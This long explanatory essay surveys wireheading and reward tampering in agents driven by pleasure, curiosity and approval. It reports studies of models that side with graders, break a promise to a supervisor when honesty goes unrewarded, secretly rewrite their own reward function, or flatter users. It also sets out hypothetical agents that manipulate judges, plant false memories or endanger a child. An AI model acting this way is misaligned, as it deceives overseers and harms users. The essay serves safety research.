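Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's attention is on the rubbish, so the button strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and putting it away. Later the robot learns that the button is what changes its habits, and considers pressing it. Pressing it would make the robot press it more often in future, but this would serve none of its existing motives. If the robot cares about putting rubbish away, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, by the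 argument for goal preservation.

One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that this argument can't single out reward as what the agent will want, because training selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot always works in a blue room, training favours robots that seek blue walls as much as robots that seek reward.

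Another reply appeals to theorems showing that certain learning algorithms will converge on the policy with the most reward. To converge, these algorithms need to try every action, or calculate as if they had. Turner points out that, by the same logic, anyone who would find cocaine very rewarding should end up crossing the world to get it. People can avoid this because nothing forces them to try the drug, and a sensible machine needn't try every action either.

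Turner limits the objection to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, and it is persuasive for agents trained that way. These methods include REINFORCE, which Africa and Ting used, and PPO, which Metoyer used. Neither experiment shows that an agent wanted reward. REINFORCE makes an output more likely when its reward exceeds a running average, so a model can learn to write high grades without learning what the grades do.

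But habits alone can cause the failure. In both experiments, the agent could tamper from the first step of training, before it had learned to care about anything else. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. That is good advice, but safety then depends on what the agent can reach and when.

*Two notions of a goal* observes that, after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off only chooses actions, while feedback still shapes an agent that keeps learning. Pressing the button can't strengthen any habit in the first agent, so it would need an existing motive to press it. The second agent can still pick up the habit by accident.

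The objection fails for an agent that explicitly plans for reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but doubts that real machines trained by reinforcement learning will come to resemble it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the opposing view of the writer Gwern, who argues that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. They disagree partly about which algorithms will matter, and a proof about algorithms that aim at reward, or about those that don't, wouldn't settle that.

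### Language models that know about graders

Turner's robot learns about rubbish long before it learns about reward, but a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning starts. It can therefore already have thoughts like "the grader will probably check this", which reward can strengthen. The 2022 essay left this case open. Turner has since said that reward-seeking now seems more likely, though still not the expected result of ordinary training.

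In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believe about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that the company's leadership prefers single ones. The other learned the reverse. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences. If each copy adopts the style it thinks the grader prefers, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

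The researchers applied the test to four stages of a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead set users against leadership, the models' choices shifted much less over training, so it is unlikely that the later models were simply better at absorbing the documents.

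A second test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. These figures show how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded, and much less honest when it did not. An ordinary honesty test could therefore make it look much more honest than it is. Training a model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

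This is the strongest evidence against extending Turner's objection to language models, but it doesn't refute the objection. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, and the model that broke its promise got both the reward and the task. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The trend comes from a single training run, and they measured it mostly on short tasks.

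Che and Wu (2026) come closer to Turner's definition in *Greed Is Learned*. They show that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a visible payoff, such as a displayed balance or score, at the expense of the real task, even in new kinds of task. But the displayed number isn't the signal that trains the model. It may be something that accompanies reward, and Turner expects agents to pursue such things.

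Wanting a grader's approval is also different from tampering with the grader. A model that seeks approval has a motive to tamper but may lack the opportunity or the inclination. In 2024 Anthropic studied whether models that had learned milder tricks, such as praising a poem they had privately judged to be bad, would also rewrite their own reward function. One did, setting it to return a perfect score of 100 without telling the user, but such cases were a tiny fraction of the trials.

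The risk of ontological capture also depends on what the agent seeks. The risk is small if it seeks a bare reward signal, because changing its concepts doesn't change the number it receives. The risk is greater if it seeks what the grader wants, because it then has to decide who or what counts as the grader. Højmark and colleagues note that when no grader is present, the approval that such a model was tracking is undefined. This resembles an ontological crisis, and the model's drive could lead it to favour whichever substitute is easiest to please.

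### Did the rats enjoy it?

Olds measured how often his rats pressed a lever and how much pain they would endure to reach it. The rats are the usual example of animals that sacrifice everything for pleasure, but neuroscientists now distinguish working for a reward from enjoying it.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) uses "wanting" for a reward's pull on behaviour and "liking" for the pleasure reaction when the reward arrives. Either can occur without conscious feeling. The two usually occur together, but researchers can measure them separately. *On the physiology of jouissance* explains that a rat's facial reactions to a taste indicate "liking", and the effort it will make to get the food indicates "wanting".

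The distinction changed the accepted view of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that this view doesn't fit addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and need smaller doses, but they don't.

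*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes experiments in which raising dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, and blocking dopamine had the opposite effect. Neither reliably changed how much the rats seemed to like the taste. People can also pursue a reward that they don't feel. Berridge describes cocaine addicts who worked for infusions, and chose them over salt water, when the dose was too low for them to feel any pleasure or arousal.

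Not everyone accepts such a sharp division. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the dissociation "apparent" and defends the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that a single specification of a reward produces both the motivation to seek it and the emotion on receiving it. The theory is economical because genes would have to specify each goal only once. It fits ordinary cases well but has more trouble explaining why people work for doses they can't feel.

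Lever-pressing therefore doesn't show that the rats felt pleasure. Heath's patients reported both pleasure and an urge to repeat it, but their reports can't show which of the two kept them pressing.

The rat experiments show that a signal delivered straight to the brain can take over an animal's behaviour, but not that the animal had pleasure as its goal and worked out how to get more of it, as the agent with a delusion box does. A rat that finds the current by accident and keeps returning to it seems closer to Turner's account, in which reward strengthens the behaviour that came before it.

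People complicate that account because they can also want pleasure for its own sake. Turner concedes that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Yet Berridge also separates "wanting" from a person's considered desires, and in addiction the two can conflict. Someone may sincerely wish to stop taking a drug, expect little enjoyment from the next dose, and still take it.

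## Curiosity: agents that seek knowledge or surprise

The delusion box tempts an agent that can raise its score by choosing what it observes. Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau compared, only the knowledge-seeker resisted it, which makes curiosity look like a safer drive than pleasure. But the word "curiosity" covers several drives, and each can get stuck in its own way:

| Drive | What raises the score | Where the agent can get stuck |
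|---|---|---|
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Anything that never changes |
| Surprise-seeking | Wrong predictions | Anything random |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Anything random, if the world contains real chance |
| Information-seeking | Becoming surer which world is the real one | Facts that are new but trivial |

### Predicting the world or finding out about it

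The prediction-seeking agent guesses its next observation at every step. It gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and tries to make as many correct guesses as it can over a fixed number of future steps. This seems like a good way to build an artificial scientist, since an agent usually has to understand its world to predict it.

However, the agent has to make mistakes to learn. Ring and Orseau explain that each wrong guess rules out at least half of the worlds the agent still considers possible, weighted by probability. If the agent starts by giving the true world a probability of 1/1,024, it will make about ten mistakes before it predicts that world reliably. Suppose the worlds containing a delusion box have a combined probability of 1/8. Then about three mistakes are enough to convince the agent that it has a box, although it still knows little else. It can now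 program the box to show the same picture forever and never be wrong again, whereas learning about the rest of the world would take about seven more mistakes.

The prediction-seeker's score depends on everything it observes, so unlike a reward-seeker, it has to blind itself to the outside world to use the box. This is dangerous if something in the world might damage its code. The agent then has to watch for threats to stay safe, even though watching leads to prediction errors.

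The knowledge-seeking agent has almost the opposite goal. Its utility is

utility = −(total initial probability of all worlds that fit the history)

and it counts this only at one step in the distant future. Suppose there are 100 equally likely worlds, and the agent's observations so far fit 40 of them, all of which contain a delusion box. Its utility is −0.40. If it tells the box to show a photograph, it will see that photograph in all 40 worlds, so it rules out nothing and stays at −0.40. If it looks at the real kitchen instead, it might narrow the possibilities to a single world and reach −0.01.

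Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box consistently. It might still switch the box on briefly to learn how it works. Their argument is also less rigorous than a proof. It covers an idealised agent that plans with full knowledge of the true world, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

### The dark room

The prediction-seeker resembles the brain as the free energy principle describes it. According to this theory, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act to minimise surprise. The standard objection is that they should then stay in a dark room. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that perception and action must serve some further purpose, since living things are not much drawn to dark rooms.

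Defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes input that is hard to predict from states that are surprising given a particular model of the world. Evolution and learning shape that model, and most creatures would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room. Suppose a person's model assigns a probability of 1/1,000 to spending all day in the dark and 1/4 to spending it at work. If surprise is log₂(1/probability), the dark day has about 10 bits of surprise and the working day has 2, even though far more happens at work.

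*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives a similar reply and adds that a bat might well expect to spend a long time in the dark. It also makes clear that the reply relies on preferences built into the creature's expectations. A human "expects" to be fed and warm roughly as a thermostat "expects" 20 degrees.

This answers the objection to the theory but doesn't solve the problem for Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker, which has no such preferences and would have no reason to leave a dark room. It also suggests a weakness in any self-modifying agent designed on the theory, though this is an inference. If the agent's expectations serve as its goal, it could rewrite that goal by modifying itself to expect a dark room, which would then fully satisfy it.

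### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for wrong predictions is vulnerable to randomness, though it has no reason to stay in a dark room. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move. The agent can't predict their exact motion, so its prediction error stays high and it stays curious, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

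The best-known test comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their agents earned

curiosity reward = (predicted features of the next picture − actual features)²

where the features are a list of numbers that summarises the picture. With no other reward, the agents did surprisingly well at video games. One version scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of 48 Atari games. The agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

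The researchers saw no problems from randomness in these games, so they built an environment where they expected it to cause trouble. The agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a goal in the farthest one. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

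This is milder than the thought experiment, in which the agent never leaves the television. But these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, which gave them a reason to leave that a purely curious agent would lack.

More training can't remove the attraction, because some of the error always remains. In a test grid from *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half of the squares show 200 black or white pixels, each set by a new coin flip on every visit. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which still has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, each time.

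*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, which fits the definitions used here. The camera works and the prediction error is real, but the error is a poor measure of learning. If the agent instead produced the noise by loosening its own camera cable, that would be input tampering.

### Telling noise from ignorance

An observation can be improbable because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, or because it knows that the world is random. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate the two by writing the probability of an observation as a sum over possible worlds:

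probability of observation = Σ (belief in a world) × (probability of the observation in that world)

The agent's belief over possible worlds represents its uncertainty, and the probabilities within each world represent noise. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker considers only worlds without chance, where an action has exactly one result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in such worlds, seeking improbable observations amounts to seeking information. When chance is possible, an agent that seeks improbable observations gets distracted by noise, so it could resist the delusion box and still spend its life watching static on a television.

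Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed a knowledge-seeker for random worlds. To keep it apart from the earlier agent, it helps to call it information-seeking. Its utility is

information gain = uncertainty about the world before − uncertainty after

with uncertainty measured in bits. An agent that can't decide between two equally likely worlds has 1 bit of uncertainty, and one that can't decide between eight has 3. Suppose the kitchen robot can watch a television that it knows shows one of 100 pictures at random, or open a cupboard that is equally likely to hold cups or plates:

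| What the agent seeks | Television | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable observations | 6.6 bits every time | 1 bit, once |
| Information | 0 bits | 1 bit, once |

The television's next picture is hard to guess, but seeing it doesn't change what the robot believes about the world, so the information-seeker opens the cupboard instead.

Orseau and colleagues show that their information-seeking agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never escape. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. In small simulated mazes, agents that seek improbable observations stop beside a tile that produces random observations, while the information-seeking agent explores normally.

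The drawback is that the ideal agent has to keep a probability for every possible world, which in the main case means every world a computer could simulate. Real systems need a method that takes less computation. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 rewarding an agent for improving its predictions rather than for its prediction errors, but *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* argued in 2017 that nobody had a practical way to measure this improvement.

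*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) discusses WorldLLM, a system that uses a language model to write and revise hypotheses about its surroundings. Raw prediction error worked best as its reward. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate.

Simpler remedies may work against only some televisions. *BAMDP Shaping* considers a remedy that would lead an agent to ignore a television switching between a few preset images, but could leave it trapped forever by a television that kept showing new ones. The paper also suggests using prediction error as a "potential", so that the agent is rewarded for changes in the error and not for its level. The agent then gains reward when it turns towards the television, loses the same amount when it turns away, and earns nothing more by continuing to watch.

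### Curiosity rewards for language models

A language model can be its own noisy television. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for writing text that it finds improbable while it trains on mathematics problems. The bonus is the average of −log(probability) over the words or word fragments in an answer, so an answer that the model was unlikely to write earns more. The training reward is

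total = correctness reward + weight × min(|correctness reward|/κ, α × bonus)

The constant κ caps the bonus, and α scales it. With a weight of 1 and κ = 4, a wrong answer that scores −1 can gain at most 0.25 for being unusual, so its total is at most −0.75. Dai and colleagues mention the risk that a model might learn to write surprising nonsense without the cap, but they don't report observing this. With the cap, their method added about 3 points to scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

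*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, raises the same concern about novelty scores of this kind, which a model can inflate by writing incoherently. It also describes INTUITOR, a method that uses the model's certainty about its own output as the only reward. This is closer to prediction-seeking than to surprise-seeking. By analogy, the risk would be that the model writes safe, formulaic text rather than nonsense, because it can be very sure of a phrase it always uses.

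Amayuelas and colleagues argue that scores like Dai and colleagues' bonus don't measure curiosity at all, because they concern the model's output and not how the world responds. They would reserve the word for a system that meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions from what it observes.
- It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them.
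- It keeps what it has learned after the text it is working from is gone.

Language models could be said to learn within a conversation, since their predictions improve as they read more. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions. But the model doesn't choose its actions for what they will teach it, and it loses the improvement when the text drops out of its context. To test how an agent chooses actions, the researchers propose offering the agent two that are about equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when the experimenters remove the curiosity signal.

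The proposal is a definition, so an experiment can't prove it right, but its distinction is useful for judging the risk of wireheading. A model has complete control over its own text, so it can easily fake a novelty score based only on that text. A score that depends on the world's response is harder to fake, though perhaps not by much.

AutoDiscovery runs experiments on real data and rewards the change in a language model's belief in a hypothesis, but that belief still comes from the model. If designers trained a model on this reward, it could learn to understate its confidence before an experiment so that its belief appears to change more afterward. This is an inference, since AutoDiscovery uses the reward to guide a search and does not update the model.

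### Is knowledge-seeking immune?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their conclusion depends on how the agent judges changes to itself. Their formula for agents that can rewrite their own code is a realistic one, so a knowledge-seeker rejects any change that would stop it exploring.

A hedonistic knowledge-seeker would have no such protection, and would replace its novelty score with one that is always at the maximum. This is an inference from the theorem of Everitt and colleagues on hedonistic agents. Exploring, the alternative to this tampering, also becomes less rewarding over time because novelty runs out. With a discount factor of 0.9, exploring is worth 3 while it earns 0.3 a step, but only 0.5 once the agent knows its surroundings well and earns 0.05 a step. A cleaning robot's legitimate reward doesn't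 run out in this way, because the kitchen gets dirty again.

The way the program calculates information gain may matter too. If it works out what the agent should believe from the history of observations, the agent gains nothing by editing the beliefs stored in its memory. But if it reads the stored beliefs, an agent facing eight equally likely worlds can edit them to show certainty about one world and gain 3 bits without observing anything. This would be input tampering, like a chess program incrementing its count of wins. Unless the program ignores losses, forgetting and relearning the same facts wouldn't increase the total, because the agent would lose the same 3 bits by forgetting that it gained by relearning.

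Limited computing power may also make a surprise-seeking agent less resistant to the delusion box. Ring and Orseau's ideal agent can predict the output of any program it gives the box, but a real agent can't predict the output of a good scrambling program, even one it wrote itself. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm or missing information can trap an agent in the same way as true randomness. A real surprise-seeker could therefore use the box to keep surprising itself, as it could with a television that shows random images.

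Curiosity also seems more exposed to ontological capture than pleasure is, because what counts as new depends on how the agent classifies things. In Burda and colleagues' agents, the features determine what can be surprising. If the features reduced every picture to "kitchen", an agent that sought accurate predictions would always be right. If they recorded the position of every crumb, an agent that sought surprise would find something new every minute. But in the two versions Burda and colleagues used most, the features came from a random network that never changed, or from one trained to work out which action the agent had just taken. Neither method selects features because they raise the curiosity reward, so the agent's drive can't bias them.

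An agent that chose its own features could change what counts as a discovery. Suppose the kitchen robot at first counts something as a discovery only if it helps explain how the kitchen works, such as why the fridge warms up at night. Then it starts to treat each arrangement of crumbs as a new kind of object, because this produces fifty discoveries a day. Its goal is still to make discoveries, but these would not have counted under its earlier definition. This is ontological capture, and it is again an inference from how the rewards work, not an experimental result.

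Measuring information in bits doesn't prevent capture. If a drawer holds 100 spoons and each is equally likely to face either way, opening the drawer yields 100 bits. Finding out whether the fridge's thermostat is broken yields at most 1 bit. An agent that shifts its attention to the spoons because they are an easy source of bits has been captured, whereas one that has always valued the spoons more has a badly chosen measure.

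The ideal information-seeker can't redraw its concepts in this way, because its list of possible worlds is fixed from the start. Real agents have to invent their own hypotheses. Amayuelas and colleagues want the most open-ended curious agents to choose what is worth predicting, and perhaps to propose their own benchmarks. Good scientists do this, but an agent with that freedom could also set itself easy puzzles. Amayuelas and colleagues list the choice of what to predict as an open problem.

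### What the experiments do to other people

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its whole world. Without an outside reward, the agent has one less thing to tamper with. But its utility function also takes no account of anyone's welfare, so it would likely harm people if doing so helped it explore.

Suppose the kitchen robot thinks it equally likely that a child in the house is or isn't allergic to peanuts. It can ask the parents, whose answer it considers 90 per cent reliable, or it can put peanuts in the child's lunch. Asking yields about 0.53 bits of information, and the lunch yields a full bit. A pure information-seeker that can do only one of these will choose the lunch, because it treats an allergic reaction only as evidence. It might spare the child if it expected to learn more from her later, but that is a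 weak safeguard. The agent also avoids inescapable traps, but this doesn't protect the child, because a trap here means something that stops the agent from learning.

Designers can combine curiosity with a task. Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp, an agent that normally pursues reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever it expects to learn enough. This gives the agent something useful to do between experiments, but pursuing reward again gives it a reason to use the delusion box. While exploring, it still has no reason to ask about the peanuts instead of testing them. The designer would have to add concern for the child to the utility function that governs its experiments, and the agent could then tamper with the evidence of harm or change its concept of harm.

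## Status: agents that seek approval or rank

A drive for approval would at least give the kitchen robot a reason to care what the parents thought of its peanut experiment, but it would also give the robot an equally good reason to hide it from them.

An agent with a status drive seeks approval, meaning that others think well of it, or rank, meaning that it stands above them. An esteem-seeking agent wants others to admire it, while a reassurance-seeking agent wants to believe that they do. These goals are quite different, but both agents will try to impress people as long as they have no easier way to get what they want. Once they can modify themselves, the reassurance-seeker can satisfy its goal completely by changing its own memory, but the esteem-seeker still needs a change in someone else's mind.

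### A program that can applaud itself

Imagine a program that writes songs for 100 human listeners. Thirty of them admire its work, and its score is the share of listeners who do, so it stands at 0.3. It could write better songs. It could also make 900 copies of itself to applaud, which would bring the score to 930 out of 1,000, or 0.93. Depending on how the designers built the program, it has several ways to reach that number:

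| Shortcut | What the program does | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the belief | Writes a false memory of 900 applauding copies | Input tampering |
| Manufacture an audience | Makes the copies, under rules that let anyone count as a listener | Ordinary reward hacking |
| Work on the judges | Has the copies send in the ratings that train its reward function | Feedback tampering |
| Redefine the audience | Starts with a goal about people, then comes to think of its copies as people | Ontological capture |

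An observer who saw only the score could not tell these apart.

### Editing the belief

A reassurance-seeking program doesn't need to make any copies, because the false memory is enough. The realistic formula won't stop it from editing its memory, since its present goal rates highly any future in which it believes that listeners admire it. An esteem-seeking program that uses the same formula refuses the edit, because it foresees that it would stop working on its songs and lose some of its 30 real admirers.

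However, the effect of one false memory may not last. New ratings would lower the program's estimate again, so the program would also have to stop reading them or change how much weight it gives them. People can't give themselves false memories at will, but they do seem to weigh feedback unevenly. Scientific American's *Compliments only, please* describes an experiment in which participants changed their opinions of themselves more after positive feedback than after negative. If each compliment raised someone's opinion of herself by 2 points and each criticism lowered it by 1, ten of each would leave her 10 points higher.

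The participants showed the same bias when they updated their opinions of other people. The bias may therefore reflect a general liking for good news about people, so the experiment is weak evidence for a special drive to protect one's own standing.

### Manufacturing an audience

An esteem-seeking program needs real admirers, and its copies may be real enough. An exact copy has the same taste as the original, so if the program thinks its songs are good, 900 copies will sincerely agree. But the program could have predicted their verdict from its own, so it learns nothing new about the songs from their applause. If the designer wanted independent judgements, the copies together count as only one listener, and the score should be 31 out of 101, or about 0.31.

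Exact copies also inherit the drive for applause, but they can satisfy it by applauding one another, because one copy's approval doesn't use up another's. Rank can't be shared this way, since only one of them can be at the top. Suppose the program is the 40th best of 100 songwriters, which puts it above 61 per cent of its rivals. If it adds 900 copies that it has deliberately made worse at writing songs, it ranks above 96 per cent of its rivals without having improved. It is still 40th, so this works only if its goal is to beat a large share of its rivals.

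People may also have a separate motive for seeking rank. *Social status part 2/2* proposes that they have a "drive to feel feared", which helps them get into a position to lead. An agent with this drive would want its copies to fear it, whether or not they liked its songs.

### Working on the judges

When an agent learns its reward function from other people's judgements, it can gain by influencing those judgements. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with another version of its world of rocks and diamonds. This time the agent doesn't know whether a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 or −1 to the user, or whether a rock is. The agent can visit an expert, who gives the correct values, or a fool, who is happy with anything and gives 1 for both. The reward function uses either answer without adjusting for who gave it.

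Suppose one diamond and three rocks are within reach, and each kind is equally likely to be wanted or unwanted. After asking the expert, the agent collects only what the user wants. After asking the fool, it collects everything. If the score counts once, at the end, the averages are:

| Whom the agent asks | Reward it receives | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2 | 2 |
| Fool | 4 | 0 |

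The agent only picks the more generous judge, without changing the fool's mind or lying to anyone. This still counts as tampering, because the user assumed the feedback would come from someone who knew the answer.

The paper's closest match to the applauding copies is AIgov, an imaginary AI that runs a city's water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents tell it what they want through a web page. While trying to improve the page, AIgov learns that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It soon approves everything it does, including its own approvals, and the residents' views count for less and less. Similarly, if the songwriting program's 900 copies each sent in one rating, they would supply 90 per cent of the data it uses to learn what a good song is.

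In other examples from the paper, agents leave the judges in place but change what they think. A robot that finds rocks easier to collect tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife. Another AI invents a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything. A third gives its user false memories of the AI doing something good that the user has not yet rewarded.

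These cases weaken the argument that esteem-seeking is the safer goal. An esteem-seeking agent has a reason to keep its own beliefs accurate, but no reason to keep other people's accurate. The user with false memories does admire the AI, so an agent that wants only to be admired has succeeded. To rule this out, someone would have to define "deserved" admiration and make that the goal.

Foresight can make matters worse, because an agent that foresees changes to its reward function may avoid good feedback as well as bad. In one variant, the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it their feedback. A realistic agent runs from both, because either could change its current reward function. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other. The paper's proposed remedies change what the agent evaluates.

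### Flattery in language models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, which can reward answers that please instead of help. Cheng (2025) uses the term "social sycophancy" for answers that affirm the user's actions, perspectives or self-image. This is broader than agreeing with what the user says. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that she did not, it has both contradicted and flattered her. Such flattery is hard to spot in a single reply, because personal questions rarely have a known right answer.

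Approval-seeking is easier to see across many answers than in one. On one Reddit forum, people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. When readers agree that the person asking was at fault, language models protect that person's self-image 46 percentage points more often than human respondents do. The models also leave doubtful assumptions unchallenged in 86 per cent of statements that contain them, and they side with whichever party is asking in 48 per cent of conflicts.

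The last figure is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on who was right. Someone with consistent values would support the same party no matter who told the story. The comparison with the forum is weaker, since strangers invited to judge are probably blunter than the poster's friends would be.

Training is a likely cause, because the human preference data that developers use also rewards sycophantic answers. This looks more like ordinary reward hacking than feedback tampering, since the model exploited a preference for flattery that the raters already had. It would become tampering if the flattery also made people rate more generously and the model learned to flatter them for that reason. The figures also do not show that a model wants approval. Turner's argument about reward suggests that training could strengthen a habit of flattery in a model with no such goal.

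Human users have a status drive too. Someone who takes every quarrel to a chatbot that sides with her is getting approval from an audience much like the songwriting program's copies.

### Approval in the human brain

People can imagine applause whenever they like, yet most of them still want real applause. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, offers a hypothesis that might explain why. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with an inborn reward function. A 2026 preprint with the same title describes the main puzzle, which is how a concept learned during life, such as "someone is insulting me", can trigger an inborn reaction when genes cannot specify in advance where the brain will store that concept.

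Byrnes's proposed answer has several steps:

1. Simple inborn detectors respond to faces, voices and eye contact, and turn a person's attention to whoever is there.
2. The brain has already learned to recognise pleasure and displeasure from its own body. When attention turns to another person, called Zoe in his example, the same circuits respond briefly to how she seems to feel.
3. If the brain classes Zoe as a friend, her apparent pleasure produces reward. The reward is larger if dealing with her feels important.
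4. Zoe is usually thinking about the person she is looking at. That person therefore learns to want her to be pleased with him in particular.

The reward depends on what Zoe seems to feel, not directly on what she thinks or sees. If she is looking at a saxophone, the inborn part of the brain cannot use that fact, because it has no concept of a saxophone. It can respond only to a small set of feelings that it already has signals for.

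Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. On his account, the reward people get from approval is different because a thought can trigger it. *Social drives 1* gives the example of someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment, and is pleased although nothing outside has changed. *Reward Function Design* explains pride the same way. A person whose friends like baggy jeans enjoys wearing them when he is alone, because he imagines how his friends would react.

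If this is right, approval can make people follow rules when nobody is watching. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it has followed a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, which would not make it follow them when the owner is away.

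The hypothesis would also weaken the usual argument for goal preservation. An agent that wants clean kitchens has a reason to keep wanting them, but someone who wants to have goals her friends would admire has no such reason to keep her current ones. If her friends admire people who change their minds, she may welcome a change. An artificial agent with this drive might therefore accept correction more readily if it admired the people correcting it.

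But an agent whose reward depends on its beliefs seems to have an incentive to edit them. Byrnes gives two reasons why people don't just sit and imagine being admired. The first is that imagined admiration brings only a weak version of the reward that real admiration does. The second, from *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), is that the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. Reward changes what a person wants, but it doesn't directly change what she believes, so it can't just teach her that everyone admires her. It can still influence her beliefs indirectly, by drawing her attention towards pleasant thoughts and away from unpleasant ones.

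He once thought that people want to be admired by those they admire, but now thinks that how much someone's approval matters depends on how much seems to be at stake. A boss's praise can matter a great deal to someone who only mildly likes her. Nothing is at stake with copies that will applaud anything, so a program with a humanlike drive for status would probably get little satisfaction from their applause.

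None of this would protect a program that can write directly to its own memory, since it could edit its beliefs that it is admired and that the admirers matter. The account is also speculative, because nobody has identified the cells that would make up the brain circuit Byrnes proposes. He expects artificial reinforcement learners to lack such a drive unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. Language models do behave somewhat as if they had it, which he attributes to their imitation of people.

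### Deciding who counts

An agent can also raise its standing by changing its idea of whose opinion matters. *Social drives 1* describes people doing something similar to avoid the discomfort of sympathy. They may come to see a suffering person as an enemy, as unimportant, or as not really a person. Byrnes is writing about sympathy, but the same changes would work for approval, because criticism hurts less when it comes from someone who doesn't matter.

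Suppose the songwriting program comes to believe that the 70 unimpressed listeners aren't serious about music. It drops them from its concept of a listener, and the score becomes 30 out of 30. This is ontological capture if the program's drive favoured the change. The program could also raise its score by redefining admiration, for example by counting everyone who finished a song as an admirer, including people who stayed only out of politeness.

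However, a good songwriter might reasonably ignore people who play each song only once. One check is to apply the rule to admirers as well as critics. If 40 of the 100 listeners played the songs more than once, and 10 of those 40 were admirers, applying the rule to everyone lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.25. A program that applies the rule only to critics drops 40 critics and keeps all 30 admirers, so its score is 30 out of 60, or 0.5.

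The check can't catch a program that tries many rules and keeps the one that rates it highest. The program might find that people who listen on Tuesdays happen to like its songs, then apply a rule based on listening day consistently to everyone. The designer would have to find out how the program chose the rule, or test the rule on listeners whose opinions the program hadn't seen when it chose.

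## Fitness: agents that seek survival or selection

The songwriting program needs an audience, which can be one it supplies itself. An agent with a drive for fitness seeks to survive or to be the one that people choose to keep. People also use "fitness" to describe agents that seek neither, which can be confusing.

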